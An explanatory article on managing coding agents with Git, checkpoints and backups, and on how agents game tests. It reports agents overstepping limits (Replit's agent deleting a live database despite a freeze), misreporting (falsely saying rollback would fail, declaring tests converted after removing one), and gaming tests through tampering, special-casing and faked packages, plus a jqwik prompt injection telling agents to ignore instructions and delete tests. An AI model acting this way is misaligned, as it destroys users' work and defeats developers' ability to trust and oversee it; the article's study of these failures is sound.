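One developer observed by Huang and colleagues said "Well, that's not nice" when his agent made an unrequested change to a file he was editing. Collisions like this become routine when two agents work in one folder. One agent's tests fail because the other is halfway through an edit, and if one agent discards its changes with `git reset --hard`, the other's uncommitted work disappears too.

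A branch is a named line of commits, and it solves only part of the problem, because a folder can have only one branch loaded at a time. A worktree is an additional folder, with its own branch loaded, that shares the project's history:

```
git worktree add ../shop-email -b email
```

This creates a folder called `shop-email` on a new branch called `email`. One agent can change the confirmation email there while another changes the discount in the original folder. Each sees only its own edits when it runs the tests, and the developer can discard one agent's work without affecting the other's. The developer still has to combine the two branches at the end, when any conflicts between them will appear.

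Worktrees separate files, but not everything that a program uses. If both agents run tests against the same local database, one can delete records that the other's tests need. An agent can also change files outside its own folder, because its commands can normally reach any file that the developer's account can. All the worktrees depend on one shared store of history, so losing it means losing every agent's commits.

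### What agent tools save by themselves

Checkpoints give some protection to developers who forget to commit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and keeps the file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. It deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the last one, unless the user changes the setting. The command `/rewind` returns the files, the conversation or both to a chosen point.

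Git cannot restore the conversation. If a developer uses Git to discard a bad attempt and continues in the same session, the model still receives a record that describes the discarded code as if it existed.

| Type of change | Returning to a Git commit | Rewinding Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the agent made with its file editing tools | Undone | Undone |
| Files that a shell command changed or deleted | Undone, if Git tracks them | Not undone |
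| Edits by most subagents (helpers that the agent starts for part of a task) | Undone, if Git tracks the files | Not undone |
| The developer's own uncommitted edits in another program | Lost | Usually left alone |
| The record of the conversation | Not undone | Undone, if the developer chooses |
| Changes to databases and remote services | Not undone | Not undone |

Rewinding does not undo changes made by shell commands, and this gap is the most likely to surprise people. Suppose the agent renames `sale_price` by changing the definition with its editing tool, then updating 30 other files with one search-and-replace command in the shell. Rewinding restores the old name in the definition but leaves the new name in the 30 files, so the program no longer runs. A similar mixture can result when a project contains links, which are entries in one folder that lead to a file stored elsewhere, because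 Claude Code skips linked files when it rewinds. It warns the user when it does this.

Other tools have comparable limits. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* also excludes changes made by shell commands. The rollback in Bob, IBM's coding agent, covers only changes made during its own tasks. Restoring a snapshot overwrites any unsaved changes in the workspace, so undoing the agent's mistake can destroy the developer's work. Replit, an online service for building and running applications, goes further than most by showing its agent's checkpoints as Git commits, each with an AI-generated description.

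Anthropic describes checkpoints as a means of quick recovery within a session and tells users to keep using version control. That seems the right way to combine the two. A checkpoint is handy for undoing the last prompt's changes, while a commit can restore a file that a shell command deleted and will still be available a year later.

### Who should commit

Gabe Goodhart, Chief Architect of AI Open Innovation at IBM, lets agents write most of his code. On new projects he runs them in what he calls "YOLO" mode, with almost full autonomy inside the project. But he always makes the commits himself, which he said in an interview published by IBM forces him to take ownership of what he considers "done". He wants each commit to hold one meaningful piece of work with a good message, and he thinks every developer should know Git intimately.

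The argument for his rule is that a commit is the last natural moment to read a change. An agent that commits after each step can make 30 commits before anyone reads one, and a developer who then finds a fault has to debug code they never understood. The agent would also have committed the flat $10 discount after its false pass, perhaps with the message "Apply 10% discount". A colleague searching the history later would have no reason to suspect that commit.

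The argument against the rule is that people are slow to commit, or away. If an agent works for an hour while the developer does something else, that hour's work has no save point unless the agent or its tool creates one. Goodhart runs three projects at once and admits that this makes it harder to keep any one problem in mind. DORA's *Version control*, a guide from a research programme at Google, argues that AI tools turn frequent commits from a good habit into a "critical safeguard", because working with them involves so much trial and error. Steinberger, an early adopter, has his agents make small commits for him.

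Much of the disagreement arises because developers commit for two different reasons, either to save work in case the next step goes wrong or to record that they have read and accepted it. Goodhart does both. For a new project, he first commits all of the agent's code unedited, which can hardly count as approval, and then works through it piece by piece. For a bug fix, he keeps much closer control and first checks that the bug has been reproduced and "that the AI didn't just claim success".

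Branches let a team keep the agent's checkpoints separate from the shared history. The agent can commit as often as needed on its own branch, while only a person adds work to the shared one. With `git merge --squash`, the developer can review the agent's whole branch as a single diff and then commit it once. A later bisect on the shared branch can't narrow a bug down further than that one large commit, so it's worth keeping the agent's branch for a while or merging in several pieces.

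If a tool lets developers approve commands individually, they can permit an agent to run `git commit` and still require approval for `git reset` and `git push`. The reset is the more immediate danger because an agent that runs it to clear up a failed attempt also discards the developer's uncommitted work. Claude Code's checkpoints can't undo this, since a shell command made the change.

### Commits and rollback in DORA's surveys

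DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) provides the largest body of evidence on these habits, from a survey of almost 5,000 technology professionals preceded by 78 interviews. AI use had a stronger positive link with how effective respondents felt individually if they committed often, and with their team's performance if they often used rollback. At the lowest levels of rollback, the report found no substantiated benefit of AI for team performance, compared with a medium benefit at the highest levels.

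DORA reports a high degree of certainty in both findings, but that certainty applies only to the statistical pattern, since the survey did not assign anyone to commit more often. People who finish more work probably commit more and also feel more effective, whether or not the commits protect them. Respondents supplied the performance ratings themselves, and the survey asked about AI tools in general, not only coding agents. It's also a little unclear what the rollback question measured, because the text describes how often people use rollback, while the chart's label refers to "rollback capability".

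According to the same report, AI use is linked to more instability, meaning more failed changes and more rework, and relying on rollback does not directly reduce it. This makes sense, because a team rolls back only after something has gone wrong. DORA suspects that rollback still helps because AI encourages larger changes, which are harder to review, and teams need to undo them quickly. In its summary, Google Cloud calls frequent commits and rollback "essential for maintaining stability", but the survey did not show this.

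The findings on small batches are more mixed. DORA measured batch size by lines per commit, changes per release and time per task. In teams that worked in small batches, AI use was more strongly linked to product performance and was associated with less friction, but it was linked slightly less strongly to individual effectiveness. DORA's explanation for the weaker link is that AI makes people feel effective largely by producing a lot of code quickly, which small batches prevent. This weaker sense of effectiveness may also explain why so few developers mention rollback and small commits when researchers ask how they control agents.

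In *Introducing the DORA AI Capabilities Model*, Storer and DeBellis (2025) draw on the survey to urge teams to become highly proficient with rollback features. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a framework for estimating financial returns, concentrates on other practices. It predicts a temporary drop in productivity after a company adopts AI and names automated testing and continuous integration as keys to recovery. InfoQ (2026) also recommends working in small batches.

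### Two deletions

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted his company's live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had instructed the agent to freeze all changes, but the instruction evidently did not stop it from running commands.

The agent then told Lemkin that rollback would not work in this case, but it did, as he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY. Replit's instructions at the time, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback reverted "any database changes", so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim against them. He told Fortune that he would now do so, because he should have challenged what the agent said about the deletion.

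Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes, because an agent without access to live data can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions.

Lemkin was lucky that his saved copy survived. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a developer who lost both the working files and the history in 2026. He had told Claude Code to work only on copies while repairing software for analysing stock-options data. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well, but the eleventh required the agent to rebuild a test folder, which meant clearing out the old one first.

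The old folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another location. These led to the developer's live files, and the clean-up followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. Only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live. The clean-up also destroyed the store where Git keeps the contents of every commit. Git could still list thousands of filenames, but it couldn't recover the files' contents.

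The account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details are hard to confirm. If it is accurate, the developer was right to ask for copies and to use Git. Committing after every step would not have saved his work, because his commits were on the same disk as the files. A worktree would have been no safer, because it keeps its history in the same place.

Smaller losses of this kind can happen without an unusual folder structure. Days after the Replit incident, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. Vanlightly discusses the case on his blog.

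### A copy that the agent cannot alter

The commenters on Reddit told the developer that he should have regularly pushed his work to a remote repository, a copy of the project's history on another machine, such as GitHub's servers. He could then have restored his commits up to the last push. Developers should therefore push before leaving an agent unattended.

A remote copy is not enough if the agent can change it. An agent with the developer's access rights can usually push, and `git push --force` can replace the remote history with a damaged one. The safe rule is to keep at least one recent copy that no command on the agent's machine can delete or overwrite. A developer can do this by giving the agent no credentials for the remote, or by letting it push only to its own branches while the server rejects forced pushes to protected branches. Someone working alone can have a second machine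 fetch the project every night, using access rights that the first machine doesn't have. The second machine should keep several dated copies, because a mirror would copy any deletion the following night.

The copy also has to include what Git leaves out. The developer in the 2026 case lost working files that may not all have been in his repository, and a push saves only committed files. Databases, ignored files and large data sets need their own backups, under the same rule about access. Restoring one of these backups into an empty folder is a useful way to test it before anything goes wrong. Lemkin didn't find out that his worked until after the agent had told him it wouldn't.

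## How agents weaken, delete or work around tests, and how often

Commits and backups help only once somebody has noticed the damage. Test gaming can make damage hard to notice, because the developer sees the same passing run as after a proper repair. It includes test tampering, which means changing the tests, or the way they run, so that wrong code passes, and special-casing, which means writing code that gives the right answer only for the inputs the tests use.

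### What test gaming looks like in a diff

Take the flat $10 discount again, with the test at $100 passing and the one at $200 failing because it expects 180. The proper repair changes one line of the function. An agent that edits the tests instead leaves one of these traces in the diff:

| Form | What changes in the diff | Why the run passes |
|---|---|---|
| Changed expected value | `== 180` becomes `== 190` | The test now requires the wrong price |
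| Deleted test | The $200 test disappears | Both formulas give $90 at $100, the only price left |
| Skipped test | A skip marker appears above the $200 test | pytest reports one test passed and one skipped, and no failure |
| Loosened assertion | `== 180` becomes `< 200` | 190 is also below 200 |
| Stand-in | The test swaps `sale_price` for a fake that returns 180 | The test checks the fake and never runs the function |

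None of these edits changes the function, so the shop still charges $190. The changed value is the easiest to miss, since it's one digit in a file that many reviewers skim.

With special-casing, the tests stay as they were and the function changes:

```python
def sale_price(price):
    if price == 200:
        return 180
    return price - 10
```

Both tests pass with 100% diff coverage, but a $300 item costs $290 instead of $270. Anyone who reads the function will spot this. The error is harder to recognise if the agent takes $20 off every price above $100 and $10 off the rest. Both tests still pass and a $300 item costs $280, but the code looks like a two-step discount that somebody might have asked for.

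Agents have also found stranger ways to get around tests without editing them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes code that tracked how often the tests had called it and changed its answer based on that number, and code that redefined what counts as equal.

The stand-in can also replace something the tested code needs. In a student report from Uppsala University, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents projects whose tests required a package the agents had no legitimate way to get, for instance because it was on a company's private server. When no rule forbade faking the package, a small agent that Matter built wrote a fake one in all 16 runs with Qwen3.5-Plus and all 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and the tests passed. In another project, an agent that lacked a secret key made one up, wrote a fake package that supplied it,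 and changed the expected value in the test to match.

The final diff doesn't always reveal tampering with tests. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) logged every command that the agents ran. In three sessions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited a failing assertion so that it would pass, ran the tests and restored the file in its next step, so the diff showed no change to the tests. In such cases, the developer's own test run after the agent finishes is better evidence than a passing run in the agent's log.

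### When changing a test is right

Changing 180 to 190 in the test is tampering if the shop wants 10% off, but a necessary update if the shop has just gone back to a flat $10 discount. The other edits have proper uses too. A developer may delete the tests of a feature that no longer exists, or skip a test while the server it depends on is down. They may loosen an assertion to allow a difference of less than a cent, because 10% off $19.99 comes to $17.991. They may also use a stand-in for the payment service so that the test suite doesn't charge real cards.

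A diff alone can't show whether an edit to a test is tampering. The developer has to know what the code should do now and whether that has changed. The test may also have been wrong from the start.

Counting every edited or deleted test file as cheating will produce false accusations. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), Google's Gemini CLI solved programming problems in a folder that also contained the test script. It deleted the script in six cases, but its solution was correct every time. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned in training to clean up its own test files. In 9 of 12 runs in a pilot by Ghosh, the small model Qwen3.5-4B edited a test that contradicted another test, and it disclosed the edit in its report every time. It sometimes called the edit a corrected typo, so a developer would still have had to decide which of the two tests was right.

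An edit that the agent doesn't mention deserves more suspicion. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a session in which an agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. The agent removed one test that kept failing, noted this in its private reasoning, and then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick.

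### Why agents do it

The usual explanation for why agents work around tests starts with reinforcement learning, which companies use as part of training coding models. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team sets up such tasks. A program takes a merged pull request from GitHub, separates the fix from its tests, and returns the project to its state before the fix. The model works on the problem and earns the reward if the tests pass. The reward depends only on the final state of the project, so a special case that passes the tests earns the same reward as a real fix.

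An automated review of Qwen's training runs flagged test tampering in 3.69% of them, tampering with the program that runs the tests in 8.25%, and code fitted too closely to the visible tests in 30%. On average, these behaviours did not help the model earn the reward. Runs with test tampering earned it 47.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs, though a model may tamper mainly on tasks that it can't solve anyway. Runs in which the model found a copy of the solution succeeded 72.3% of the time. The team then removed tasks with misleading tests and monitored what the model did during each run. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of problems solved through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This is good evidence that what is rewarded affects how often a model games its tests.

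The developer's instruction also contributes. "Make the tests pass" sets the same target as training did, and an agent can reach it without fixing anything. But dropping the phrase doesn't help much. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 tasks with contradictory tests. Both models gamed more than 85% of these, whether they were told to pass all tests or only to implement the description. GPT-5's rate fell to 1% when it was told to stop and explain any test that conflicted with the description. Matter likewise asked agents either to make the tests pass or to report whether they passed, and the agents faked the missing package in all 24 runs with each wording. Models seem to treat passing tests as the goal even when nobody says so, which is what we would expect if they learned it in training.

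Repeated test failures play only a limited part in gaming. Of the 55 special cases that Ghosh collected, 16 were in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any test. A long series of failed runs did not make gaming more likely. However, Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several attempts raised the average rate of gaming on one set of tasks from 33% to 38%.

Agents can also delete tests because of a prompt injection, an instruction planted in text that a model will read. In 2026, Johannes Link, the developer of the Java testing library jqwik, released a version that, on every run, printed a line telling AI agents to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. Control characters hid the line from people at a terminal, but an agent receives the raw output. Jacobs, in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, reports that Anthropic's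 Claude recognised the line and ignored it, and names nobody who lost tests. After a user objected, Link, who opposes generative AI, described the behaviour in the library's documentation. Prompt injection has nothing to do with rewards for passing tests, so an agent that never games a test could still follow such an instruction.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong and colleagues measured gaming by giving agents tests that could not be passed honestly. They took existing programming problems and had a language model change one expected value or add a second test that contradicted the first. In the shop example, the request would be for 10% off, but the test would require a price of $190 for a $200 item. The instructions said that the description took priority and that the agent must not modify the tests, so any passing run was gaming.

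Ghosh reran the single-function part of this benchmark in November 2026 with newer Anthropic models. The table shows the share of impossible tasks that each model passed.

| Experiment | Model | Kind of task | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 | Real projects, one expected value changed | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 | Real projects, contradictory tests | 54% |
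| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 | Single functions, one expected value changed | 2.9% |
| Ghosh, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Single functions, one expected value changed | 43% |
| Ghosh, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Single functions, one expected value changed | 5.6% |
| Ghosh, 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Single functions, one expected value changed | 3.3% |

No model in Ghosh's experiment passed a task with contradictory tests. With those tasks included, the rates of gaming the tests are 21.7% for Sonnet, 2.8% for Opus and 1.7% for Haiku. Opus, the most capable of the three, and Haiku, the least capable, both rarely gamed the tests, so a developer can't assume that a stronger model is safer or riskier.

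Sonnet's 43% and GPT-5's 2.9% come from different setups, so they don't show that models have become worse since GPT-5. Ghosh's agents could edit the tests and run commands, and they had three attempts. GPT-5 had no tools and ten attempts on the single functions, and its prompt included an instruction to stop if a test was wrong. Sonnet's rate seems stable under Ghosh's conditions, because a later batch of 60 tasks gave 40%.

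The models also differed in how they gamed the tests. In the real projects with contradictory tests, Claude models did at least 79% of their gaming by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used four different methods. All 55 examples that Ghosh collected were special cases in the code. A developer who watched only the test files would have caught most of the Claude models' gaming in those projects, but none of Ghosh's examples.

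After each session, Ghosh also asked the agent to report what it had changed and why, and all 55 reports named the special case. During the sessions, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 special cases, mostly because they wrote hardly any text for the user. A report in an ordinary session may leave more out, because Ghosh's question invited disclosure and his agents had no reader to impress, but asking for one takes only a single message.

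### Tasks that have an honest solution

Most tasks can be solved honestly, and agents game the tests much less often on those. Gabor and colleagues used 154 hard programming puzzles. They left the test script and some of the tests in the agent's folder, where it could edit them, and hid the other tests. Nine of the puzzles had faulty tests, which either accepted only one of several right answers or contradicted the puzzle's rules.

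| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **145 puzzles with sound tests** | | | |
| Wrote the test answers into the code | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Wrote a rule of thumb that fits many tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| **9 puzzles with faulty tests** | | | |
| Wrote the test answers into the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

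Nine puzzles are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large, and it suggests that gaming depends partly on whether the tests accept correct code, which developers can control. When a test rejects correct code, the agent can only fail or game the test. The audits of SWE-bench found such tests in a benchmark that engineers had already screened.

Claude Code's rules of thumb resemble the shop's two-step discount. Gabor and colleagues don't count them as gaming in the strict sense, since an agent that can't solve a puzzle may offer a rule of thumb as its best effort. The developer still gets a false pass if the tests cover too few cases. Three of the rule-of-thumb solutions also passed the hidden tests.

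In a May 2026 revision, Gabor and colleagues added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found no clear trend in gaming over time, though Anthropic's reasoning models gamed the puzzles less with each generation. They caution that the puzzles stayed the same while the models improved, so newer models may be gaming harder tasks instead.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried much larger tasks. Their 30 assignments range from a small text parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature alone, and the held-out tests combine the same features as a user would. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

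*gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed*

Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 showed gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the program that managed its attempts. Gaps tended to be larger on larger tasks, although size explains only about a fifth of the variation between runs. The widest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

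In one case, Codex faked a C compiler by working out in advance what each visible test should print and storing the answers in a 2,900-line table. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program managing the attempts kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests. A developer who asked for five versions and picked the one with the most passing tests would make the same choice.

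Deliberate exploits like this were rare. In most runs with a gap, the features worked separately but failed together. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping feature couldn't find columns that its joining feature had added. In the shop, a discount and a coupon would each work alone, but an order with both would apply only one. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That seems too broad, because an agent that overlooks an interaction has written an ordinary bug that the visible tests didn't cover. Both are false passes for the developer who merges the code, but the 43 to 48 points don't measure how often agents cheat.

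Adding more visible tests helped only in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap for the database shrank from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

### What the companies report about their newest models

The most recent figures come from system cards, the reports AI companies publish on their own safety tests of new models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0%. When the prompt told the models not to game the problems, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%. These figures are second-hand, and they can't be compared with the earlier ones because Zhong and colleagues used different problems.

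OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, across more than 54,000 simulated tasks of the kind OpenAI staff give to Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover misbehaviour in general, so the share that concerns tests is unknown. The card also states that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the flags depended on reading that reasoning, some of the drop may come from misbehaviour that was harder to detect. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

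OpenAI's announcement of Astra cites another evaluation, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. This measures whether an agent stays within its permitted scope, but an agent can do that and still weaken a test, for example by changing a value in it from 180 to 190.

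Gaming can also distort outside measurements of what a model can do. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task Sol used its trial submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

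| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. A developer who chooses an agent by its benchmark scores has reason to ask how the testers treated passes gained by cheating.

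### Real sessions

Zhang's figures come closest to reflecting ordinary work. She and her colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation that also develops software for analysing agents, had a language model review about 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of behaviour. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the others from Transluce's own use of agents.

Monitor evasion means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by disabling tests or merging pull requests without authorisation. Overselling means making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the agent's own work, such as declaring an unfinished task done or claiming an approval that a reviewing agent never gave. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, for example if unreviewed code went straight into production.

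| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

At a rate of 1.9%, a developer who runs five sessions a day would see a severe case of monitor evasion about once every two working weeks, but might never see one at Transluce's own rate. The two groups differ in users, projects and models, and it is unclear from this comparison which of these matters. Zhang warns against using this data to compare models for the same reason.

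The 1.9% rate of severe cases in the public sessions covers more than tests, so the rate of severe test tampering must be lower. Counting milder cases would raise it. The rubrics were designed to avoid false alarms among severe cases, so they probably missed some. Special-casing fits neither definition unless the agent also misdescribes what it did. Zhang's results are compatible with those of Milanese and colleagues, who found that agents deleted tests less often than people did in the pull requests they studied.

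### Why the high rates don't carry over to daily work

The rates of 43% or 76% come from tasks where the agent could only game the tests or fail. In daily work, most tests agree with the request, and an agent that can do the job has no need to game them. How often a developer meets gaming depends on how many tasks are impossible as well as on the model:

*overall rate = share of impossible tasks × gaming rate on those + share of other tasks × gaming rate on those*

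Suppose that 3 tasks in 100 are impossible because a test contradicts the request, and that the agent games 43% of these and 1% of the others. The overall rate is then 0.03 × 43% + 0.97 × 1%, or about 2.3%. If 10 tasks in 100 are impossible, the rate is 5.2%. Nobody has measured the share of impossible tasks in ordinary projects, so these inputs are guesses.

The experiments also differ from daily work in other ways. The agents had nobody to ask, while an agent in a live session can stop and ask the developer a question. Some benchmarks sent the agent back to the same failing test up to ten times. On the other hand, the puzzles were short, and the gaps Zhao and colleagues measured suggest that false passes become more common as the work gets longer.

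Impossible tasks arise in ordinary projects, often unintentionally. Suppose a shop changes its discount from $10 to 10%, but an old test still expects a $200 item to cost $190. If the developer asks for the new discount and forbids changes to the tests, no honest solution can pass, and the agent is in the same position as in the experiments. A missing password for a company's package server has the same effect, and Matter's agents faked the package in nearly every run when no rule forbade it.

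## What a weakened test does to developers' trust

An ordinary bug in an agent's work mostly makes a developer doubt the change that contains it, while a weakened test also makes them doubt every earlier change they accepted because the tests passed.

In contrast, Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, describes a gap left by an agent that hadn't tampered with anything. He had built a social app for his friends with Claude Code, which then wrote 154 end-to-end tests (tests that operate the whole application as a user would). They covered logging in, commenting, song battles and much else, but missed something important. He could fill a gap like that by adding a test, and the existing 154 would still check everything they did before. If the agent had loosened one of them to get a passing run, he would have had reason to reread the other 153.

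### What a passing run is worth after gaming

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The tests catch 24 of the wrong ones, and the developer rejects those. Of the 76 changes that pass, 70 are right, or 92%. Now suppose the agent games the tests so that 12 of those 24 pass. Then 88 changes pass, of which 70 are right, or 80%. The test results look the same for all 88, so the developer can't use them to tell which 18 are wrong.

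*share of passing changes that are right = right ÷ (right + wrong but missed + wrong but gamed)*

| Caught changes that the agent games | Changes that pass | Of these, wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 24 | 76 | 6 | 92% |
| 2 of 24 | 78 | 8 | 90% |
| 12 of 24 | 88 | 18 | 80% |
| 24 of 24 | 100 | 30 | 70% |

In the last row the tests are worthless, because the developer would do equally well by accepting every change without running them.

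The agent also looks better when it games the tests, because 88 of its changes pass instead of 76. An honest agent would have to be much worse at programming for only 80% of its passing changes to be right. With the same tests, which catch four in five wrong changes, this would happen if it got only 44 changes in 100 right. About 11 of its 56 wrong changes would pass, so 44 of its 55 passing changes would be right. But its other 45 changes would fail, and the developer would soon stop relying on it.

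Twelve gamed changes in 100 is probably an overestimate for ordinary work. The rough estimates in the previous section were between two and five, which is closer to the second row. But a developer who has just found one weakened test doesn't know which row applies. To find out, they would have to reread the passing changes, and 88 of them at ten minutes each would take almost 15 hours.

Test tampering also does damage that outlasts the change. If the agent loosens the $200 assertion from `== 180` to `< 200` and a colleague later corrects the discount, the weak assertion remains. The suite will then pass even if another change brings back the flat $10 discount.

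### Developers who caught an agent gaming

Several developers have published accounts of agents that deleted tests or falsely claimed success. These accounts show how the developers noticed and what they did next, but not how often agents do this.

The most detailed is *That time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), which Jesse Vincent published on his blog, Massively Parallel Procrastination. In autumn 2025, he noticed Claude Code taking one assertion out of a test. A day later, it got rid of a whole file of tests in a project he was working on. On the third day, he interrupted it as it was about to run `rm -rf **/*test*`, a command that deletes everything with "test" in its name. (A file called `latest_prices.csv` would have matched too.)

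Vincent then opened five new sessions, told each one that it had been deleting tests, and asked why. Four gave nearly the same answer, which he paraphrases because he no longer has the logs. They said his instruction file made all tests the agent's responsibility and described even one failing test as akin to the failure of the project, and that if there were no tests, none could fail. He added one line, "The only thing worse than a failing test is a reduction in test coverage", and says the problem has never recurred.

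The explanation is plausible, but the five sessions' answers are weak evidence for it. The sessions had no record of the deletions, and Vincent's question told them what had happened, so their answers were guesses based on the same instruction file. The fact that the deletions stopped is better evidence, but Anthropic also released a more reliable model that November, and Vincent doesn't report taking the line out again to see whether the deletions came back. He kept using agents, but he now advises people writing prompts to think of the model as a "lazy pedant" and to look for ways it could do what they asked without doing what they wanted.

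Kent Beck, who popularised test-driven development, complains in *Persistent Prompting* (2025) that he has to keep repeating the same rules to coding agents, including one about not deleting tests. Aktagon's *Augmented Coding* (2025), which summarises another of his essays, lists disabled or deleted tests among the signs that an agent was going off track, along with unnecessary loops and features he hadn't requested. He responded by watching the intermediate results closely and having the agent write one test at a time from a plan, starting each only when he said "go". This probably catches a deleted test early, but it takes up the attention that an agent is supposed to free.

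Beck's distrust extended beyond tests to agents' comparisons of how fast his code ran, which he describes in *Genie Fight* as inconsistent or overly optimistic. As with the tests, the agent doing the work was also producing the evidence about it. He responded by using one agent to measure and another to optimise, in separate environments where they could not communicate. In *Genie Wants to Leap*, he says the risk of deleted tests and faked implementations lies mainly in large refactorings, which restructure code without changing what it does. During one, an agent can make many small changes and end up with code it can't get working again. His remedy is to keep the old and new versions side by side and test at every step.

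Confronting the agent seems to achieve little. Zhang cites an account by the writer Jon Stokes as an example of agents that cheat, apologise when caught and then cheat again. A colleague's apology is usually some sign of how they will behave next time, but an agent's apology is text that the model generated in reply to a complaint. A new session starts without it unless someone writes the lesson into a file that the agent loads. Some agents in Zhang's real sessions even reasoned that they should not disable tests and then did so without telling the user.

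*Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the networking blog ipSpace.net, quotes Beck describing the genie as "claiming success even though the code doesn't work at all" and saying that nobody knows what can be done about it. The blogger reports the same experience with new code, though he finds agents acceptable as code reviewers.

### Survey figures on trust

The newest large survey covers trust in AI in general. In it, 14,304 people told Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

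| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or no use of AI tools | 0.5% |

Nearly half of the respondents trust AI output on the condition that they can check it. Running tests is one of the easiest ways to check code, but a gamed test makes that condition seem met when it isn't.

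Stack Overflow's headline figure of 87% combines every answer that expresses some trust. The company calls this a huge increase from 31% in 2025, but the two figures aren't comparable because the answer options changed. In 2025, respondents said whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% distrusted it and 33% trusted it. A developer who accepts AI code only after checking it could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and counted towards the 87% in 2026 without any change of mind. Stack Overflow's own publications also give different figures for trust in 2025. Besides 31% and 33%, *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* gives 29%, down from 40% a year earlier.

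Developers can like AI tools without trusting them. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 62% of respondents and 71% of daily users view AI at least somewhat positively. All these percentages come from people who chose to answer. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so they may not represent developers worldwide.

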